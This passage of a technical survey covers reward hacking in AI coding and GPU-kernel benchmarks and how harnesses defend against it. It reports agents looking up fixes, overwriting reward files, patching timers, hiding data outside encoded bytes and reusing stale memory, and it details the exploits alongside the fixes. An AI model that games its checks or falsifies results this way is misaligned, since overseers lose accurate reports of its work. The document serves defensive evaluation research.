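Jain also had a model audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro under the standard harness. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Those runs account for about 55 points of the 87.1% score, but sealing the harness lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently have solved about three quarters of those bugs without looking up the answer. Retrieval therefore inflated the benchmark score by about 14 points. It would do more damage in reinforcement learning, because training would reward retrieval in all the runs behind those 55 points.

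Scores could also drop because the restrictions block honest work. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks, which suggests that this effect is small, though another model might rely more on the network for honest work. Jain concludes that newer models hack far more than older ones. The small drop doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is honest in general. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), METR found that the model tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode.

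Jain calls the proxy a best-effort control. An agent could still use the pytest trick through an allowed registry, unless the proxy also blocks newer releases of the package under repair.

### The file system

Building a project leaves copies of its code on the disk. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents recovered missing functions from a build folder and a second source directory. The clean-up has to cover build output, logs, caches and installed copies of the project, including those outside the project folder. After cleaning up, the MiMo team had an agent search for remaining leaks, and repeated the clean-up until the agent found none.

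The tests and expected outputs should never be on the agent's machine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which only the submitted patch moves to a separate environment for grading, so changes to the agent's machine don't directly affect the result.

The submitted code still has to run next to the tests, so the grading environment needs its own protection. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, present 69 tasks in which an agent extends its own code over 5 to 15 steps. A grading program, the verifier, checks each step:

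1. It copies the agent's files into a separate container, an environment with its own file system, and rebuilds the program from source. It ignores any finished program that the agent left behind.
2. It runs the program under an unprivileged user account, which can't read the expected outputs or write to the reward file.
3. If the task is to make code faster, it generates the inputs at grading time, with different ones for correctness and speed, so stored answers don't help.
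4. It stops all the agent's processes before it computes the reward.
5. It gives zero if the build fails, if grading runs out of time, or if any group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

Without the last rule, a program could stop the test run after ten easy cases out of 100 and leave a record with no failures. The second rule fixed a vulnerability that the team found by attacking its own verifiers. In one task, a submitted program opened the file of expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases.

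Some of these tasks use official test suites that anyone can download, so the verifier also runs altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen, such as Ethereum tests with different account balances.

### Shared memory and the reward file

File permissions don't help if the harness loads the candidate into its own process, as a Python harness does when it imports the candidate as a module. The candidate can then read the expected output from the harness's variables, or replace the function that compares the two outputs. The defence is to give the candidate a process of its own:

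1. The harness computes the expected output and keeps it in its own memory.
2. It starts a new process for the candidate and sends it only the input.
3. The candidate returns plain numbers or text. A more complex object could carry code that makes it "equal" to anything.
4. The harness ends the candidate's process and then compares the outputs.

*KernelZero* (2026) describes a harness for GPU kernels that runs each candidate in a separate process and gives the candidate and the reference their own copies of the inputs. Otherwise a candidate could overwrite an input before the reference used it. A separate process hides the answer only if the reference runs somewhere else. (The clock needs similar protection.)

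The reward file needs protection because a submission that can change it can bypass every other check. In an early version of one Multi-step SWE task, a background process left by the submission overwrote the file with a reward of 1. The verifier now passes the score through a channel that the agent can't write to. A harness that uses a file should delete any existing copy before grading and treat a missing file as a reward of zero.

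### Searching a sealed environment

*Coding or Cheating?* tested whether models look for the answer even when none of these routes leads to it. Gui took 20 tasks that models solved only some of the time from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). The agents had no network access, no later commits and no permission to change files, so they could only read the code and propose a fix. Eight models and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each task three times.

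Gui counted three kinds of behavior as attempts to cheat: looking for commits made after the base commit, reading Git's raw storage, and searching the disk outside the project. Gui didn't count listing the full history with a routine command or remembering the fix from training. Nearly every model made at least one attempt, and there were attempts on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label, were trivial.

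The detailed results for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks give these counts:

| Model | Tasks with an attempt in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 of 10 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 of 10 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (baseline) | 0 of 10 |

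The counts leave out package queries on a task about a broken build, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Across the eight models, attempts occurred in 42 of 80 combinations of model and task. The share of individual runs with an attempt is lower, possibly as low as 42 in 240, or 17.5%. Some of the attempts may be innocent. On one task, GLM-5.3 only listed installed source files and libraries, which an engineer might do for good reasons.

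In one clear case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole repository and that the copy might still contain the fix. It then searched Git's storage, tried the network and looked for a second copy of the source.

Opus 4.8 made no counted attempt on any of the 20 tasks, and Gui concludes that Anthropic's recent models no longer have the problem. But in Jain's audit, the same model looked up the fix online in 57% of its runs. The two studies used different prompts, tasks and permissions. Jain notes that attempts rose when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

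### Is the search a learned habit?

Gui argues that the models learned this behavior in reinforcement-learning environments that leaked the answer, and that it persists when the answer is no longer leaked. *Coding or Cheating?* includes no training experiment, so evidence for this explanation has to come from other work.

Some of it supports the first half of the claim. New ways of fetching the fix emerged late in Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, while the network was still open. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracks Qwen3-32B during reinforcement learning in environments that still contained the later commits, and presents its use of certain Git commands as evidence of reward hacking. That measure is weak because one of the commands is the routine listing that Gui counts as honest. Neither report tests whether the habit carries over to a sealed environment.

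MiMo-V2.6-Flash still searched for the answer on four of the ten tasks, although its developers cleaned the training environments, gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero, and report that such hacks stayed below 2% of training runs. A model can pick up this habit by imitating transcripts of other models, even if its own training has no leaks. But some leaks may have remained in MiMo's training. Gui cites a Vals AI blog post titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer".

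Models also search much less when someone tells them not to, which suggests that the behavior is not a fixed reflex. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three models with the network on and off, and with and without an instruction to solve the task independently. The results for GLM-5.3-Flash on SWE-bench Multilingual are typical:

| Instruction | Network | Runs with an attempt | Tasks solved |
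|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | on | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| Standard | off | 83.3% | 75.1% |
| Solve independently | on | 9.8% | 75.3% |
| Solve independently | off | 9.4% | 75.0% |

Cutting the network barely reduced how much the models searched, but it removed most of the benefit. The instruction reduced both the searching and its benefit. This may be because models treat looking up a fix as permitted unless the prompt forbids it, as an engineer with a real bug might.

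Leaky training can probably teach the behavior, but Gui's results don't show that it did so in these eight models. A direct test would train one copy of a model in leaky environments and another in sealed ones, then run both in Gui's sandbox. Whatever the cause, an instruction is no substitute for isolation, since 16% of AuraForge runs ignored one.

Even when isolation doesn't stop agents from searching for answers, it can stop the search from helping them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that agents in hardened training environments still searched the history in 21% of runs, but solved 56.6% of the tasks in those runs, compared with 60.0% overall. Searching may not have caused the lower rate, since agents may search more often when a task is hard.

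### Costs and limits

Every route that a sealed harness closes also has legitimate uses. Engineers read documentation online, install packages and study old commits to understand why code was written the way it was. A model can therefore fail in a sealed harness when it would have done well with normal tools, and training there prepares models for conditions that users rarely impose. Zeng and colleagues left the public network open for 13 of their 69 tasks, all of which involve moving old software to newer platforms. Jain prefers tasks from private projects, where the agent can have normal tools because the answer isn't online.

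Isolation can't remove what a model memorized in training. Zeng and colleagues looked for memorized code in a task to speed up simdutf, a public text-processing library. In the median submission, 9% of the new lines appeared word for word somewhere in the original library, and the highest share was 21%. Some of those matches are coincidences, but the check would miss memorized code that the model had reformatted or renamed.

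Isolation also does not catch code that is simply wrong. The incomplete transaction schedules and faulty softmax kernels described earlier would have passed even in a perfectly isolated harness.

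## Round-trip and end-to-end checks

Some operations have an inverse, such as compressing a file and decompressing it. For these, a harness can test a candidate without storing any expected answers, so there are none to leak. It draws an input x, runs both operations, and checks that

decode(encode(x)) = x.

This round-trip check works on any random input and needs no reference implementation. It applies to several common tasks:

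| Task | Encode | Decode | What the round trip leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Shrink a file | Restore it | Whether the file got smaller |
| Serialization | Turn a program's data into bytes | Rebuild the data | Whether other programs can read the bytes |
| Encryption | Scramble a message with a key | Unscramble it | Whether someone without the key can read it |
| Format conversion | Turn a spreadsheet into a text file | Turn it back | Whether the text file follows its format |
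| Translation between programming languages | C to Rust | Rust to C | Whether the Rust program works |

If two different inputs had the same encoding, the decoder would return the same result for both and get at least one wrong. A candidate that passes on every input therefore loses no information. The check puts no other requirement on the encoded bytes.

### A compressor that passes without compressing

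Suppose a search has to produce a file compressor. A candidate whose compress and decompress functions both return their input unchanged passes every round-trip test without making any file smaller. To prevent this, the search should require candidates to pass the round-trip tests, then reward them for a smaller total encoded size across a set of realistic files.

A size requirement doesn't help with encryption, where code that returns its input unchanged also passes a round-trip test. If the task is to implement a standard cipher, the harness can use published test vectors, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs. No test of this kind can show that a newly invented cipher is secure.

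An encoder and decoder can also share a mistake. Many file formats store the length of the data in front of the data. A length of 1,000 takes two bytes, 3 and 232, because 3 × 256 + 232 = 1,000. Suppose the format puts the 3 first, but the candidate's encoder and decoder both expect the 232 first. The two mistakes cancel and the round trip succeeds, but any program that follows the format would read the encoded length as 59,395.

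A separately written decoder exposes this mistake. The harness tests the candidate's encoder by running its output through the format's standard decoder, and tests the candidate's decoder on files from the standard encoder. Test vectors can replace the standard encoder. They should pair compressed bytes with the file they decode to, because one file can have many valid encodings and a better compressor will produce different bytes. If the search invents its own format, there is no standard decoder, and the format can store the bytes in any order.

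A candidate can also pass by keeping the data outside the encoded bytes. Its encoder saves the file in a temporary folder and returns a single byte, and its decoder reads the saved copy. This candidate would top any ranking by size. To prevent this, the harness runs the encoder in one process, collects the bytes, and destroys the process and its files. It then starts the decoder in a fresh environment that receives only those bytes.

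Separate environments also catch honest mistakes. A serializer might write a time as 14:00 without recording the time zone. The round trip then succeeds on one machine but fails if the decoder runs on a machine set to a different zone.

The decoder's own code can hold data too. If the harness scores candidates on 100 known files of one megabyte each, the decoder can contain all 100, and the encoder needs only one byte to identify each file. The files then appear to shrink by a factor of a million. Counting the decoder's size removes the gain, because the decoder is about 100 megabytes. Using new files for each scoring would also defeat this candidate, but not one with a huge dictionary of English phrases, which does help on new English text. The dictionary's size matters if the decoder has to be sent with every file, and much less if people install it once and use it for years.

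An encoder can also hide data in less obvious places that the harness doesn't count. If the harness lets the encoder return several files and adds up their sizes, the encoder can split the data at every byte equal to 5 and drop that byte. The decoder then joins the files in order, putting a 5 at each join. About one random byte in 256 equals 5, so a random file of a million bytes appears to shrink by about 3,900 bytes. The missing information is in the boundaries between the files, which the harness didn't count. The harness should accept a single string of bytes and choose any file name itself.

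### Why random data can't shrink

No compressor could save 3,900 bytes on random data if the encoded bytes were its only output. There are 2^n files of exactly n bits. To shorten one by k bits or more, the encoder has to return a string of at most n − k bits, and the number of such strings, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

Each compressed string decodes to only one file, and there are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) strings of at most n−k bits. So less than a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit files can shrink by k or more bits and still be recovered exactly.

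With n = 3, for example, there are eight files but only seven shorter strings, so at least one file can't shrink. Only three strings have one bit or none, so at most three of the eight files can shrink by two or more bits. Real compressors work because ordinary files are a tiny, patterned fraction of all possible files.

The harness can use the bound to test for hidden data by drawing 1,000 random bytes and running the candidate on them. The chance of saving one byte, or eight bits, is below 1 in 128. The chance of saving ten bytes is below 2^(−79), or about 1 in 600 billion trillion, which is small enough to ignore even in a search with 100,000 candidates. If the original bytes come back intact from a compressed file of 990 bytes or fewer, either information reached the decoder by another route or the bytes weren't really random.

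The harness has to rule out the second explanation, so it should take the bytes from the operating system's source of randomness. A generator that starts from a 32-bit seed can produce only about four billion different files. A candidate that works out the seed can send its four bytes instead of the file's 1,000, and the decoder can regenerate the file from them.

A candidate can pass this test if it uses its hidden channel only on files that look like text, so separate processes are still necessary. Random bytes are also a poor test of the compression code. They almost never contain a long run of one value, so they would not reveal a run counter that overflows after 255 repeats. The round-trip tests need repetitive files, ordinary files and an empty file as well.

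### Round trips through a language model

Researchers can use the same property to grade a language model. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model write three descriptions of each piece of code, then removed the code and had the same model rewrite it from each description. They used unit tests to decide whether the new code was equivalent to the old. A model's round-trip correctness is the share of its rewritten versions that pass.

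This means people don't have to write task descriptions. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the usual scores across seven models of the time. The round-trip scores were much lower, partly because a model can fail at either half of the round trip. DeepSeekCoder 33B, the best of the seven, scored 40.2% on the round trip and 75.6% on the usual test.

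The team then applied the method to 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects. Before using a piece, they deleted it and ran the project's tests. For about 40% of the pieces, the results didn't change, so the team discarded them because the tests could not have distinguished a correct rewrite from an empty one.

A model can sometimes rewrite the code without using the description, because the surrounding lines make the answer obvious. To measure this, the team replaced each description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting score. For DeepSeekCoder, the descriptions accounted for 30.4 of the 40.2 points. For PaLM 2-S, the weakest model, they made no measurable difference.

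Like the do-nothing compressor, a model that copies the code instead of describing it can get a perfect score by copying it back. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely in ordinary models but warn that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model on the round-trip score. Their limit of 128 characters per description is a weak size requirement, because the pieces of code were 32 to 384 characters long and the shortest would fit whole.

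The method can also miss mistakes because the same model describes the code and rewrites it from the description. A model that always described descending order as "ascending", and read "ascending" as descending, would lose no points. Using a second model for the rewriting would expose this, but a second model that programs well would then get a low score whenever the first wrote bad descriptions. The team chose a single model for that reason, which makes sense for comparing models but less so for checking that a description is true.

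Comparing outputs by text overlap can bring the do-nothing problem back. In a code-editing version of the test, the model had to describe a change and then make it from the description. Gemini Pro reproduced the edit exactly in 12.9% of cases and the smaller Gemini Nano 2 in 5.2%. On BLEU, a measure of text overlap, they scored 73.7% and 72.3%, because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so the unedited version already overlaps heavily with the right answer.

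In a round-trip test of code translation, a program that translates C to Rust could put the original C in a comment, and the program that translates the Rust back to C could copy that comment. The harness can prevent this by deleting comments before the reverse translation, but it also has to compile the Rust program and test it directly.

### A cache that discarded nothing

An end-to-end test runs the candidate inside the whole system and scores the final result. The candidate has to work with the system's real interfaces, but the final score might not depend on whether the candidate performs its own function correctly.

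*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a search for a rule that chooses which tokens (words or parts of words) a language model keeps in its cache. The harness scored the model's answers on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks. In the final evaluation, the winners of two runs scored 95.6 with 88% of the tokens supposedly discarded, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. The team thought this was suspiciously close, inspected the tokens, and found that both programs had kept all of them.

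This happened because the search had deleted one step from the original code. Given five tokens and room for two, the original code rearranges the five positions so that the best two come last, then takes the last two. Without the second step, the rule returned all five positions, and the surrounding code kept whatever it received. The answers were excellent because the language model still had the whole text. The rule was in effect the compressor that returns its input, and the harness had no size requirement.

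With the missing step restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing method scored 70.6 under the same conditions, so neither program improved on it.

The same edit appeared in a separate run of 1,500 steps, this time in code that the search was not supposed to change. Comments in the file marked the part the model could edit, and the selection code lay outside it. By step 1,073, the run had a legitimate program that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the tokens. At step 1,264, a program with altered selection code scored 95.6 and replaced it. OpenEvolve, the search software, gave the model no instructions about the markers, and its editing tool applied changes anywhere in the file.

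The team's remedy is to check the candidate's output when it is returned. The rule must return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no duplicates, and every position must exist in the text. A program that breaks any of these conditions is invalid and gets no score. The team also proposes that the editing tool reject changes outside the markers. In a simpler design, the candidate would return only a score for each token and the harness would select the positions, so the candidate would have no selection step to alter.

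The checks are weaker for rules that keep whole blocks of tokens, including the rule the team recommends. These rules can't always match the budget exactly, so the team lets the block-selection code determine how many tokens to keep. The checks require only that the kept positions are valid and distinct, that there is at least one, and that their number is the same for every text in a batch. A rule that kept every block would pass, but an upper limit equal to the budget rounded up to a whole block would prevent this.

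### Benchmark kernels inside real models

Parts can also pass every test in isolation and then fail inside the system. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to AI-written GPU kernels. It took tasks from real AI models and had five agents try to beat the kernels that production software already uses. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Dr. Kernel (a model trained to write kernels), and KDA and AKO (two systems built on general coding agents).

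A kernel counted as a winner if it gave correct results in isolation and was at least as fast as the production version. The team then put each agent's winners into 11 complete models. Each agent produced two sets of winners, which makes 110 deployments, and only 22 of them ran correctly without changes. Where a set failed, the team removed the kernels responsible and tried again. These are the results for the sets in which the agents wrote each kernel independently:

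| Agent | Speedup on whole layers, tested alone | Models that worked with all winners | Models that worked after removals | Overall speedup in those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| Claude Code | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| Codex | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |

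In 86% of the cases where the team could identify why a kernel had to be removed, the kernel either conflicted with the software that compiles the model or crashed on array sizes that the isolated tests never used. Those tests already used sizes recorded from real runs, but only up to five cases per operation. (*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers plan to keep updating its problems from production traffic.) Other sets of kernels passed every isolated check but still ruined the output. One made the image generator FLUX produce only textures.

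Stricter isolated tests would catch some bad kernels earlier. The verifier in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* rejected 1,487 kernels that the usual test accepts, and accepted only 14 that the usual test rejects. But isolated tests never compile the whole model, so they can't reveal a conflict with the model's compiler.

Kernels can also fail in combination. A model layer calls lower-level kernels, and the isolated tests used the production versions of those kernels. When Oliaro and colleagues switched to the agents' own lower-level kernels, 26 of the 71 winning layers (37%) gave wrong results. This can happen when each kernel's error is within the tolerance but the errors add up. The number of correct winning layers rose from 45 to 80 when the agents rewrote the higher-level kernels to use their finished lower-level ones.

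The overall speedups are small partly because a faster kernel only shortens its own share of the running time. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the total running time falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/σ). Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 10% of the time therefore saves 5%. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and found that generated kernels could affect between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. At 8.9%, even infinitely fast kernels would make the system only 1.10 times as fast. In the FastKernels tests, the image-recognition model YOLOv10 became up to 2.2 times as fast, but language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

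Tests of whole models also need their own tolerance, because two correct runs can produce different text. Oliaro and colleagues ran each unmodified model twice to measure its normal variation, g. For language models, they measured d, how often the new kernels changed the model's choice of next token. Each output gets full credit if d is at most g, none if d is 0.5 or more, and (0.5 − d)/(0.5 − g) in between. A model counts as working if its average credit is at least 0.9. When g is close to zero, a set of kernels that changes one token choice in 20 can still pass. The team reports that halving or doubling the thresholds does not change the ranking. But a limit this loose could let real errors through, so the stricter tests on individual kernels are still necessary.

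The final ranking score is the product of speedup, correctness and the share of models that work. An agent that submitted nothing would leave the production kernels in place and score about 1.00. KDA scored 1.11, and all the other agents scored below 1. Claude Code scored 0.35, although it had matched or beaten KDA at every level of the isolated tests. KDA runs the same Claude model with added steps for planning and review.

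An end-to-end failure doesn't show which kernel caused it. The team removed the kernel named in the error message or, if none was named, repeatedly split the set in half to find the faulty one. With one faulty kernel among 64, this search takes about six runs of the whole model.

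## When the reward is speed

A harness that rewards speed has to measure time as well as check the output, so a search can raise its reward by falsifying either the timing or the check. The reward is usually based on the speedup over a baseline such as PyTorch. Unlike the result of a correctness check, which is only pass or fail, the speedup grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero.

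Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used such a reward to train a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. A wrong kernel earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 0.3 + baseline time / kernel time.

A correct kernel that matches PyTorch's speed earns a reward of 1.3. If it could make the timer show a hundredth of the true time, it would earn 100.3. In one version of the training, the model writes 16 kernels per task, and each kernel is reinforced according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 15 honest kernels earn 1.3 and one that fakes its time earns 100.3, the fake is 3.9 standard deviations above the average and the honest ones are 0.26 below it. Training would then discourage the correct, honest kernels. A cap on the reward wouldn't help in this case, because a single higher reward alongside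 15 equal ones is always 3.9 standard deviations above the average, however large it is.

Time is also easy to mismeasure on a GPU. The main program adds kernels to a queue, called a stream, and continues without waiting for them to finish. A harness that reads the time straight after launching a kernel therefore measures only how long it took to request the work. To time the kernel itself, the harness has to wait for the GPU to finish, which is called synchronization, or put markers in the stream before and after the kernel and measure the time between them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model falsified both the output, by having its "kernel" return the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and the time, by disabling synchronization.

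### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA and then speeds it up by evolutionary search. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). But *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of only 1.34 times across the 250 KernelBench tasks, with speedups of 50 times or more on a few, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

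The company already knew its system could cheat, because it had thrown out some early results in which the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. The company also checked its best kernels on a range of inputs, then released more than 17,000 kernels as verified. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested some of them and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

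Within days, Sakana AI apologized, tightened the harness and promised a revised paper. The company said that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases" and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. According to the corrected report, the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases".

One common hack listed by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab fits the description of a memory exploit. The harness runs the reference implementation first, and the answer stays in memory after the program releases the block that holds it. The candidate kernel then allocates memory for its output, receives the same block and does nothing. The harness finds the right answer there and records almost no running time. Filling the released memory with junk before the candidate runs would prevent this.

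In September 2025, a largely overlapping team published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. Removing the tasks they considered flawed reduced it to 1.49. They list 88 such tasks, 74 of them at least partly because a language model judged the reference code inefficient or redundant. The diagonal-matrix task is one of these. The new system ran it 51 times as fast as PyTorch, which required no cheating because the reference treats the diagonal matrix as a full one and spends most of its time multiplying by zeros.

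Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several starting states and input configurations, and estimates running time in more than one way. On its tasks, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Some of that gain was specific to the array size timed during the search. Kernels for two simple operations did worse on other sizes, while a kernel for part of the image-recognition network ResNet kept its advantage.

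### Protecting the timer

NVIDIA published a larger benchmark in March 2026. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and had coding agents write fast solutions to them. The harness and a judge together rejected 589 submissions as hacks, or 14.5% of the total:

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computed in lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% |
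| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work in a stream that the timer doesn't cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved an answer and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other hacks | 29 | 0.7% |

The kernels in the first row really are fast, but their output is faulty. Those in the next three rows, about half of the total, made the measured time wrong or meaningless.

The harness reports the average of three trials, each with 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed ones. It protects the measurement in several ways:

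1. It gives each candidate its own process, runs one candidate at a time on each GPU, and fixes the processor's frequency so that times are comparable.
2. Before every timed run, it overwrites a 256-megabyte block of GPU memory. This clears the GPU's cache, where data from the previous run would otherwise make the next one faster.
3. It copies the inputs to a new memory address for every run, so a candidate that saved an answer under the old address can't find it again.
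4. It bans extra streams, waits for all GPU work to finish, and counts the program's threads, so that no work continues unseen after the timer stops.
5. It checks the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after the candidate runs. A Python program can replace a function that belongs to another module, but the replacement has a different address.
6. It accepts only ordinary PyTorch arrays as output. Some candidates had returned an object that did the computation later, when the harness compared it with the reference.

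The third defence is incomplete because copying an input changes its address but not its values. A candidate could still recognize the input from a sample of its entries, as Twinkle's eigenvector program did. Lin and colleagues rely on the judge to catch this kind of caching.

A second example shows why the input values should change between runs. One submission used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay quickly. The first pass computed the right answer, but the recording left out the kernel, so every timed replay did nothing. (This could have been an honest mistake, since the recording used a different stream from the kernel's library.) If the inputs had kept the same values, checking the output after the timed runs would not have caught this, because the correct answer from the first pass was still in memory. The remedy for Twinkle's program would also work here: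 the harness uses new values for every timed run, generated while the timer is off, and checks the output afterwards.

Running each candidate in a separate process protects later candidates from earlier ones, but it doesn't protect the timer if the timing functions run in the candidate's process. An unchanged address is only moderate evidence that a timing function still works, because a candidate might alter other code the function relies on. A second timer in another process gives a rough cross-check. If a kernel is reported to take 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 runs should take about a second plus overhead, so a total of ten seconds would need an explanation.

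These defences also have drawbacks for honest code. Without extra streams, a kernel can't overlap independent pieces of work, although the baseline it has to beat may do so. Lin and colleagues accept this because the large kernels in language models usually gain little from several streams. Their harness relies on PyTorch's memory manager, which can keep memory after a program has released it. This can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that need more than half of the GPU's memory. Clearing the cache is harsher than real use, where the previous operation has often just left its result in the cache.

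Times can be misleading even if nobody cheats. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, which can hide differences in speed when the work itself is just as short. Suppose starting takes 10 microseconds, and the work takes 3 microseconds in one kernel and 1 in another. The second kernel does the work three times as fast, but the total times are 13 and 11 microseconds, a speedup of only 1.18. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that ran for only microseconds, and enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

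The winner's curse affects times as well as test scores. If timing noise has a standard deviation of 2%, the apparent winner among 1,000 equally fast kernels will look about 6.5% faster than it is, so the harness should time it again.

### Faster than the hardware allows

One check works even if the candidate controls the timer. A GPU can do only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second, so every computation has a minimum time:

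minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. Each of the roughly 16.8 million entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 137 billion operations in total. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the GPU can do this while it calculates, so the minimum for the whole task is 0.138 milliseconds. If the harness reports 0.1 milliseconds, the kernel has skipped work, used lower-precision arithmetic or falsified the time. The lab also recommends a closer look at any kernel that comes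 very near the minimum, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware.

The check can't detect a false time that is still physically possible. If a kernel takes 0.30 milliseconds but makes the timer show 0.15, its reported speedup doubles and still looks plausible. There is more room for this kind of cheating when real kernels are far from the physical limit, as they often are. Lin and colleagues report that a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum possible time. A harness that rejects only impossible times would also give its highest rewards to kernels that fake times just above that minimum.

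The check can also flag legitimate kernels. Suppose the diagonal-matrix task uses 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on the same GPU. If the harness counts the operations in the reference code, which multiplies full matrices, the minimum is again 0.138 milliseconds. A sensible kernel multiplies each row by a single number, which takes only about 17 million multiplications. Moving the data takes about 0.02 milliseconds, so the kernel could legitimately run nearly seven times as fast as the supposed limit allows. NVIDIA's tool for calculating limits has a related weakness, because it uses the shapes of the arrays but not their values. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

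They also use the limit in the score. If L is the minimum time, B the baseline's time and T the candidate's, a correct kernel scores

score = 1 / (1 + (T − L) / (B − L)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A false time can raise the score above 1 only by going below the limit, which prompts an inspection, whereas a plain speedup has no maximum. A cheating kernel can still rank first, because a false time of 51 microseconds beats a true time of 75.

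### A slow baseline

A speedup can be misleading even when the candidate code is legitimate and the timer is accurate, because the baseline may be slower than the code people would really use. This was the main problem Zhang and colleagues corrected in KernelBench-Verified.

KernelBench times PyTorch in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's GPUs since 2020 also have a faster mode called TF32, which uses 19 bits of each number when multiplying matrices and can be up to eight times as fast. A candidate that turned on TF32 and called NVIDIA's standard matrix library would appear to beat PyTorch easily, although any PyTorch user could get the same speed by adding one line of code. Turning on TF32 made the PyTorch baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

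With this baseline and the hidden inputs described earlier, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. The two corrections mattered to different degrees on different tasks:

| Tasks | Original method | After one correction | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |

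In proportional terms, the baseline accounts for about 60% of the fall on single operations and about 95% on chains. Much of the running time in the chains goes to matrix products, which TF32 speeds up. The single operations include many simple functions like ReLU, which TF32 doesn't speed up and for which shortcuts are easy to write.

On a single task, a slow baseline inflates every candidate's speedup but doesn't change which candidate is fastest, because the harness divides the same baseline time by each candidate's time. The inflated speedup misleads anyone deciding whether the winner is worth using. Cheating by falsifying a time, by contrast, can put the wrong candidate first.

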